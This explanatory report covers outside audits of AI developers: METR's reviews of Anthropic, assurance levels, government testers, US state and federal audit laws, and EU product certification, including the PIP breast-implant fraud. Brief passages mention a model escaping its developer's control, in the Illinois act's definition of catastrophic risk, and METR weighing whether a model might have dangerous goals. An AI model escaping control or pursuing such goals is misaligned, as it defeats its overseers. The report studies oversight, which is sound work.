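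One remedy is for METR's staff to read documents on Anthropic's laptops, so that METR does not need to store copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse data that no outsider may see. The auditor would have to trust that system, and the company would need to show that it had not tampered with the system.

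Reports can also be released in different levels of detail to different readers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full November report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. Lawmakers could then judge the redactions without revealing the secrets to competitors, as long as nobody leaked them.

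METR's practice of commenting on redactions takes fewer resources and already works to some extent. In 2025 its comments led Anthropic to publish more. Setting the permitted categories of redaction in advance should also help, because it gives a company less room to remove a passage just for being embarrassing.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues depend mainly on how much the auditor has to accept on the company's word. Higher levels take more time and staff, because the auditor must independently gather evidence that an auditor at a lower level would accept from the company.

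A level 1 auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. A level 2 auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

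At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. Level 4 adds enough independent evidence to rule out deception by the company on any matter important to the findings. Auditors at lower levels may detect such deception but cannot rule it out. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues want developers to help test methods for both.

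The proposal does not assign a level to each of METR's projects, but its descriptions suggest the following.

| METR's work | Nearest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's reports, October 2025 to May 2026 | 1 | METR mostly checked Anthropic's arguments, using documents and answers that Anthropic supplied |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 | It covered one model, over ten business days, mainly with the company's own data |
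| Frontier Risk Report | 1, with some features of 2 | It looked at how whole companies used AI, but each company supplied the private information and could leave |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | 2 in depth, but not in breadth | METR analysed internal data and questioned staff for weeks, but about only one kind of risk |

None of this work could rule out deliberate deception. In the November assessment, for example, METR studied internal data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. A company that wanted to mislead METR would have had to falsify several kinds of records consistently and hope that no interviewee contradicted them. That is much harder than writing a misleading report, but not impossible. The proposal puts the best existing work at only level 1, even though three METR employees are among its many authors.

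Brundage and colleagues also warn against what they call an abstraction error, which means judging the whole from a part or a simplified picture of it. The simplest case is judging a company by one well-behaved system. Suppose an evaluator correctly finds that a developer's public chatbot refuses every dangerous request. The developer may also have a more capable model that only its employees use, which writes code for the company's own computers. The developer's security may be so poor that a criminal could steal either model and remove the safeguards. The chatbot test would not cover these risks.

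The Frontier Risk Report avoided part of this error by assessing companies and their internal models instead of a single release. METR also refused to extend good results from one model to the next without further evidence. Anthropic had argued in its report on Opus 4.6 that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar to Opus 4.5. METR had seen private information about how the two differed, and thought the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to offer much reassurance about Opus 4.6.

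### Government testers

Britain founded its government evaluator, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the measurement institute. METR says it works with both, as a partner of the British institute and a member of a consortium that NIST runs.

Neither government gave its institute the legal power to demand a model or block its release, so the institutes rely on agreements with developers. In August 2024, for example, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the British institute had used versions of its models with some safeguards removed and seen parts of its internal policy guidance. It also said that CAISI had found two new security holes in ChatGPT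 Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

Government testers have an advantage over METR in national security. They can employ people with security clearances and compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, which a company may not be allowed to see. But using classified knowledge also limits what they can publish.

The two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but the public often learns of their findings mainly from the developer. In 2025 CAISI published a detailed and critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone could download the models. If an institute criticised an unreleased American model in the same detail, the developer might be less willing to share the next one.

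The American government has other ways to put pressure on developers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could test leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not create a licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, from October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice. After the Anthropic case, developers may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

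The government finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train its model to answer them and an attacker could learn from them what the government fears. Those reasons do not apply to the list of risks covered, the standard for passing or the consequences of failure. Until the government publishes these, a buyer who hears that a model has been through federal testing cannot tell what it was tested for or whether it did well.

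### Would compulsory access produce better evidence?

The argument for voluntary access is that companies reveal more to people they trust, whereas a company facing a regulator may let its lawyers answer every question as narrowly as the law allows. Anthropic's dealings with METR give this some support. During the March review, Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment in its report had flaws in its method, and that an automated check of its training tasks had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. METR might not have thought to ask about either. In the November assessment, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw forecasts for a future model and data on how Anthropic divided its computing power, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

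The opposing case is that an evaluator that companies can shut out will be careful not to offend them. The best evidence for this is METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report. METR said that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this had influenced its decision to let them leave silently and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it could not firmly defend it and did not think it mattered much to the conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a buyer choosing between them would want those comparisons. METR stands by its conclusions, though a reader of the summary commented that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

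Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw from the work because of conflicts of interest if it were held to the standards for financial auditors. METR's policy is to avoid such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

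Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its criticism of the August risk report. That criticism is evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public. But it was not a severe test of METR's independence, because Amodei had already warned that month that AI was speeding up AI research and had called for the industry to slow down. A finding that threatened a profitable release would be a harder test. Gyges's point about authority still holds, since Anthropic gave METR its access and no law prevents the company from ending it.

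The two arguments are compatible. Much of the candour came from technical staff answering questions from people they respected, and the caution came from the company's power to end the arrangement. A law could guarantee evaluators access and the right to publish while leaving room for informal conversations. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offered as a precedent, work in banks' offices alongside their employees, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings.

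## AI audit laws in New York City, Illinois and California, and the White House accord

METR has inside access to Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic allows it. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to show that auditor unredacted documents. In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate the auditors, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of the year. These arrangements are too new to judge by their results. But New York City has enforced a law on audits of hiring software since July 2023, and that law's record shows how such laws can fail.

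### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions. The employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias within the year before using it. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice that it will use the software. The auditor does not need a licence, but must not have helped to develop, sell or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

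The audit compares how the tool treats men and women, different racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of these, such as Black women. For each group, the auditor works out a selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool selects. The impact ratio is then:

selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 80 of 200 male applicants (40 per cent) and 45 of 150 female applicants (30 per cent), the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. For tools that score applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median instead of the selection rate.

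In 1978, American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 complies if it publishes the figure, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

The ratio is easy to calculate, but a good result does not show that the tool picks suitable people. A tool that selected applicants by tossing a coin would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. The audit does not cover age or disability. The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If a fair tool selects 40 per cent of all applicants, it has a one in four chance of selecting six or fewer from a group of 20, which gives a ratio of 0.75 or less.

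These weaknesses have mattered less than the shortage of audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some employers may have posted audits that the students missed, but a job applicant would probably have missed them too.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters also read CVs can decide that the software's scores count for no more than the recruiters' opinions, and that it therefore needs no audit. Nobody outside the company can check how it weighs the two. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might use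 it in a way the law does not cover, or might be ignoring the law. Los Angeles did not have this problem with its hygiene grades, because a restaurant could not plausibly claim that the rules did not cover it.

Employers also have a reason to interpret the rules narrowly. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. An employer with no audit is penalized only if somebody notices, and the penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so 100 days could cost about $149,000.

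The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. Applicants who do not know that an employer has used such a tool are unlikely to complain about it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

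More inspectors would help. The city could also ask employers above a certain size to state publicly whether they use such software and, if so, why they think the law does or does not apply. An investigator could then prove that a statement was false.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois left companies less room than New York did to decide whether the law covers them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* was signed by the governor on 6 July 2026. Its audit rule applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. From January 2027 these developers must register with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of them. Outsiders can then notice if a well-known developer is missing, which they cannot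 do for New York's employers.

The act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover bias, privacy or bad medical advice.

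From January 2028 each large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages these risks, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects models from theft. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with that part of the act. California and New York State have similar rules on frameworks but do not require yearly audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

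The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, but does not need accreditation and may audit the same company indefinitely. Gujarat's old system had stricter rules on qualifications and rotation, and its auditors still filed false reports. Illinois will charge large developers a levy to cover the cost of administering the act, but it did not create a similar levy to pay auditors.

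The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This improves on the voluntary reviews, in which the company decided what to share. But the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who cannot keep notes may find it hard to defend a critical finding later.

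In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Internal controls are the procedures and responsibilities meant to make a company follow its own rules. The auditor must also describe the method, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

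Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The act exempts unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain the full report in some cases.

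A developer that skips the audit, makes a misleading statement about its risks or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The prospect of a bad report that customers, investors and journalists can read may deter developers more than the fine.

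### What a clean Illinois audit would show

Under the Illinois act, an auditor will check a developer's conduct against a framework that the developer wrote. The act requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer choose the thresholds. A developer could set them very high, follow its own procedures and receive a clean report on a dangerous model. Similarly, Boeing's flight-control software met a specification that was itself wrong.

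The penalties may encourage weak frameworks, because a company can be fined for missing a test it promised to run before every release, but faces little risk of a fine if it promised only to test "as appropriate". The auditor can recommend better procedures for complying with the act, but need not say whether the company's thresholds are sensible or how dangerous its models are. By contrast, Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would require the evaluator to say whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of the risk.

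Even so, checking compliance can uncover serious problems. For example, an auditor with access to TRUSTe's records could quickly have found that TRUSTe had missed yearly checks. An AI company might skip a test when a release is late, or give a safety team responsibility without the power to delay a launch. The act requires the auditor to examine the authority of the senior staff in charge.

The act also lets a determined auditor examine the substance of a developer's claims about risk, because the auditor must check compliance with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer publicly calls the risk from its model very low, the auditor has grounds to ask what evidence supports this, much as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and a cautious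 auditor may only confirm that the company had some evidence.

Much will therefore depend on how auditors interpret their job, and the act contains little guidance. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards of this kind for company accounts, but none exist for judging whether an AI developer's safeguards work. Cooley, another law firm, notes that AI audits require complex judgements about model safety and how well safeguards work, which most companies' existing audits do not cover.

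Cooley also warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. If companies route their safety discussions through lawyers to protect them, the auditor may learn less. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the first compulsory one. This would help them fix problems early, and the act does not require them to publish the trial's results.

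### California's bill and its changing contents

By July 2026, California had not enacted any AI audit requirements. Legislators had removed them from at least four bills, including the one that became the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. The committee's analysis suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. Two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, are meant to supply some of those rules.

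SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that descriptions of earlier versions are now misleading. It began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep records. A month later Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote it to let private organisations designated by the attorney general certify AI models. A developer sued over injuries or damage could have used certification as a defence. A later version weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove.

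The defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also more reason to look for a lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the losses from the certifier's mistakes. The January 2026 version dropped the defence. Under SB 813 as enacted, a court may consider an audit done to an identified standard as relevant evidence, but the audit is not conclusive.

By the summer the bill's main feature was a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, which would have written two kinds of standard. An AI system would have met the minimum compliance standard if it satisfied the requirements of California law, and the advanced safety standard if it went substantially further and achieved demonstrable results. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), a select group of auditors, would have applied the advanced standard.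 A good developer could then have distinguished itself from one that did only what the law required, much as carmakers can use Euro NCAP ratings to show that their cars exceed the legal minimum.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It argued that no seven people could have enough expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport, cybersecurity and everything else AI is used for. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also complained that the bill left unclear whether the standards would be advisory or in effect binding on companies, and whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public comment and court review. TechNet, a trade association, objected that developers would face conflicting requirements in different states, citing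 proposals in Ohio and Connecticut.

The objection about expertise is reasonable, though it is weaker for a commission that mostly selects and adapts other people's standards. The committee suggested giving the commission more staff, or having working groups draft standards for it to approve. In July, after comments from various groups, McNerney agreed to changes that would require the commission to align its work with existing audit standards where practicable, avoid making companies repeat similar audits, and include a practising accountant.

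In late August legislators went much further and removed the commission and both kinds of standard. These had been the main target of the Chamber's objections, although the legislative record does not show that the objections led to their removal. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), senators had passed the January version by 31 votes to 7 and approved the final one by 39 to 0.

### What California enacted

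SB 813 now gives the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, which must publish criteria for designating IVOs by January 2028. Applicants will have to show that they can assess the risks of AI systems, have qualified staff and are independent of the companies they assess. They must also disclose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

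The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must consider false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and any conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence.

No company has to use an IVO, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as flexible. The agency must convene working groups of experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards, but it will not have to write its own safety standard. Two IVOs could therefore assess the same model by different methods and reach results that a buyer cannot compare.

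AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, it requires them to join a state register before selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit in California. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the act and its earlier drafts, shows that auditors must pay a fee and describe their services, procedures, standards and any relevant qualifications. The agency does not have to test their competence.

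Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have an interest that would impair their judgement. Their reports must state the scope, results and supporting evidence, and any gaps in the evidence or access they were given. Disclosing these gaps would help readers more than most of the other requirements, but the act requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company.

The act also limits movement between auditors and the companies they audit. Someone who was responsible for a system at a company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, but they can take one as soon as the audit ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

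The act exempts licensed accountants from its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them. This makes it easier for the large accounting firms to enter the market. Their experience suits audits of internal controls, though they would need to hire specialists to judge a model's behaviour.

Members of the public and auditors' own employees can report misconduct through the agency's website. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and can refer the case to the attorney general. The agency will not have to publish complaints, so the register may not show buyers that an auditor is under investigation.

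Another late change to SB 813 limits what these laws can achieve. Until the last week of August, the bill defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted definition, which AB 1405 shares, is an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. California, like Illinois, therefore ended up with audits of companies' procedures. METR's tests of what a model can do would probably fall outside this definition, so METR could continue them without registering.

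Auditors must display their registration numbers in their advertising. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but customers could still easily mistake a state number for state approval, as visitors seem to have misread TRUSTe's seal. Every lawful auditor will have a number, so it cannot help customers tell good auditors from bad ones. IVO status could help if the agency sets demanding criteria and rejects some applicants.

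Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. She added that audits work best against a defined set of expectations. OpenAI welcomed the laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

### The federal draft and Virginia's study

A federal proposal would combine Illinois's compulsory audit with a version of California's IVOs. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and suspend any IVO that broke the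 rules.

The IVO would check compliance and also assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, which the Illinois act does not require. The center would receive the results directly and could refer problems to the attorney general. The public would see only periodic reports that combined findings from different audits, so a buyer might not learn how a particular developer had done.

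A discussion draft invites comments and has no legal force. If Congress passes an audit law, Illinois's emergency management agency can designate it as an alternative to the state act, so that developers don't have to comply with both. The agency can do this only if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports are at least as strict as the state's.

Virginia has been more cautious. Its SB 384, which had become law by July 2026, instructs state officials to study the feasibility and effects of a system of IVOs, but does not require anyone to be audited.

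### The White House accord

The White House has obtained promises from AI companies without a new law. The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

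The companies will therefore choose their auditors before those standards exist. They cannot easily judge who is qualified until they know what the auditor must check, so they may choose firms they already work with.

Critics, including Avani Desai of Schellman, a firm that sells such audits, say the accord does not define who counts as an auditor or what makes one independent. A company could therefore claim to have kept its promise by hiring a financial auditor with no knowledge of AI, a consultancy that helped design its safety programme, or a group like METR. Illinois's law, by contrast, rules out auditors with a financial interest in the developer.

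The main arguments for starting with voluntary audits are that they can begin sooner and that they provide experience before the details become law. The companies are due to have auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins, and Congress could take much longer to act. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to find suitable standards was to build a trial testing system and learn from it. Early audits could show which documents are useful, how long the work takes and where companies and auditors disagree. A legislature that set the detailed requirements first might get them wrong and leave them in place for years.

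Voluntary promises can also sometimes be enforced. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, as it did with TRUSTe. An AI company that announced an external audit and never held one might face a similar case. A case over a weak audit would be much harder to bring, because the accord does not define a good one.

The early audits may also influence the compulsory ones. Illinois will require auditors to follow "best practices" in 2028, and the 2027 audits of these six companies will probably be the main example. If the companies give auditors broad access and publish critical findings, they will each find it harder to offer less in Illinois, but they can argue that brief, private audits are normal if the first ones are done that way.

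### The regimes compared

| | New York City | Illinois | California | Federal draft | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Employer relies mainly on a hiring tool | Large frontier developer, every year from 2028 | None for developers; auditors must register from 2029 | Large frontier developer, twice a year | Promise by six companies |
| Standard | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The act and the developer's own framework | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The act and the adequacy of safeguards | Minimum internal controls, due January 2027 |
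| Auditor's qualification | Independent; no licence | Competent; no financial interest | Registration; IVO status is optional | Federal licence | Not defined |
| Access | Data on the tool's selections or scores | All reasonably necessary material, unredacted | No legal right; the auditor must report gaps | Unredacted records and staff | Presumably agreed by contract |
| Publication | Summary of results | Summary and redacted report | Details of auditors, not audit results | Combined findings only | No announced duty |
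| Sanction | Up to $1,500 per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Auditor's removal from the register | Referral to the attorney general | None specific to the accord |

Of these laws, New York City's is the only one in force that requires an auditor to measure what an AI system does. The measure is narrow, but two competent auditors with the same data should get the same figure. The Illinois audit covers far more, including whether a company's controls are good enough, which competent auditors could reasonably disagree about. The choice of auditor therefore matters more in Illinois, but in both places the audited company makes it. Even the federal draft would let a developer pick any licensed IVO. European regulators similarly license private assessors, and manufacturers choose among them.

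## European product certification: breast implants and the AI Act

European governments license private organisations called notified bodies to assess risky products before they go on sale. The system dates from the 1980s and covers products from toys to heart valves. The EU's AI Act extends it to some AI. In the system's best-known failure, a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, kept certifying its quality system.

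### How a product gets its CE mark

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe the process in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. EU law sets "essential requirements", which state in general terms what a product must achieve. Private standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, then write the technical details in a harmonised standard. Once the European Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that products following it meet the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers may prove compliance in other ways, but most use the standard because it is easier.

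For products classed by law as low-risk, the maker checks its own work and applies the CE mark. For riskier products, it must first hire a notified body to check its work. These bodies are called "notified" because a national government notifies the Commission that they are competent. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the reform. Unlike cars, these products don't need a public authority's approval before sale.

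The CE mark is therefore the maker's own declaration that the product complies with EU law. Unlike a toaster with the UL mark, which a third party has tested, a toaster with the CE mark may have been checked only by its maker. If a notified body was involved in checking production, its four-digit number appears beside the mark, but the number does not show whether the body tested the product, read the design documents or only audited the maker's quality system. Buyers also cannot use the mark to tell whether one product is safer than another.

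### Industrial silicone in PIP's implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world. To save money, it replaced the approved medical gel, made by the American company NuSil, with a much cheaper industrial one. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen date this decision to around 2000. The French criminal investigation found that PIP had used the industrial gel from October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

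TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also examined and approved the implants' design, because the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance.

PIP's purchasing records contained signs of the fraud. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP deleted the records of its industrial gel purchases from its computer system. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that it also forged invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal, but the French investigation found no falsification in the records for NuSil gel. If the investigation was right, an auditor who compared the gel bought with the implants made could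 have noticed the problem without having to detect a forgery. The French courts also found that PIP's employees hid the industrial gel only when they heard an audit was coming.

Doctors eventually noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often (Euronews, 2021). French inspectors visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. By then, according to common estimates, 300,000 to 400,000 women had PIP implants. Many could not find out whether they were affected, because few countries kept adequate implant registers. PIP had also used the two gels at random, so a woman who knew she had PIP implants could learn what was in them only by having them removed. The French health ministry recommended removal as a precaution.

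In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland states that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud. In court it added that matching gel to implants was complicated, because PIP bought many materials, kept stocks and cancelled orders, and that nobody would do this without a reason for suspicion. It also argued that the rupture rate from 2002 to 2007, about 0.04 per cent, was normal for the industry.

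The rules at the time support TÜV Rheinland's argument about testing. Its argument about the records is weaker for 2004, because PIP would have needed about three years' worth of gel in stock to make so many implants that year without buying more.

### What the courts decided

PIP went into liquidation in March 2010, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, asked for €40,000, and Germany's federal court referred questions from her case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a maker's business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. It also held that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide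 when a patient could claim damages.

The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim. On the evidence it could consider, TÜV Rheinland neither knew nor should have known about the fraud before she received her implants.

French courts disagreed for years over whether the certifier TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed this in 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018, so about 1,700 women did not have to repay their compensation, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018). In May 2021 the Paris appeal court again found TÜV Rheinland liable in that case, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reports.

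In a second, much larger group, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others, whose documents did not show that they had the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports an award of €3,000 each.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties. The auditors had looked at PIP's purchasing department, and the court accepted that the missing gel was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. But it cancelled the ruling on compensation because the Aix judges had held the certifier responsible from April 2001, even though the fraud began in late 2002 and the audit that should have exposed it took place in November 2004. The court sent the question of compensation to another court, so these women still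 had no final decision on what they were owed thirteen years after the fraud was discovered.

Whether a certifier must compensate patients therefore depends partly on the country and on the evidence presented in court. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen also point out that this kind of certification is not designed to catch fraud and works largely because most manufacturers are willing to follow the rules.

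### Surprise visits, and a plan to reduce them

The EU adopted a stricter regulation on medical devices in 2017, and it has applied since 2021. Notified bodies must now visit makers without warning at least once every five years and take samples to compare with the approved design. They must also check that the raw materials a maker has used match the number of products it has made, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

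The regulation also made it harder to become a notified body. Applicants must meet detailed requirements on independence, organisation and staff qualifications, and experts from the Commission and other member states help the national authority assess them. The stricter rules contributed to a shortage of notified bodies. The EU extended the deadlines for older devices several times because notified bodies could not handle the work, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*.

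In December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax these rules. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) describes plans for more remote audits, fewer routine ones and unannounced visits only "for-cause". Certificates, which now last at most five years, would generally have no expiry date, according to a UK Government memorandum. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, argues that notified bodies could then concentrate on riskier products and companies with poor records.

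The notified bodies objected in an open letter. TÜV-Verband, the German certifiers' association, warned in a July 2026 press release, *Medizinprodukte*, that many defects would be found only after somebody suspected a problem or a patient was hurt. It also said the reform endangered the certifiers' finances, so they have an interest in the outcome. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December, and the association complained that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety.

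The PIP case supports the certifiers' position on surprise visits. A visit for cause happens only if somebody notices a problem, and PIP's auditors looked at the purchasing department without noticing that the approved gel was missing. On a random visit, they might still have found the industrial gel. But one visit in five years is a weak deterrent. MedTech Europe's idea of choosing companies by risk could catch more problems if the notified body had good data and kept some visits random.

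### Which AI systems need a notified body

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices and lifts, if those laws require a third-party assessment. The second is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and border control. For both groups, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name (the "provider") must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve adequate accuracy and security. The two groups follow different routes to the CE mark.

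| High-risk system | Who makes the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| The other listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in regulated products | Usually the notified body that assesses the product |

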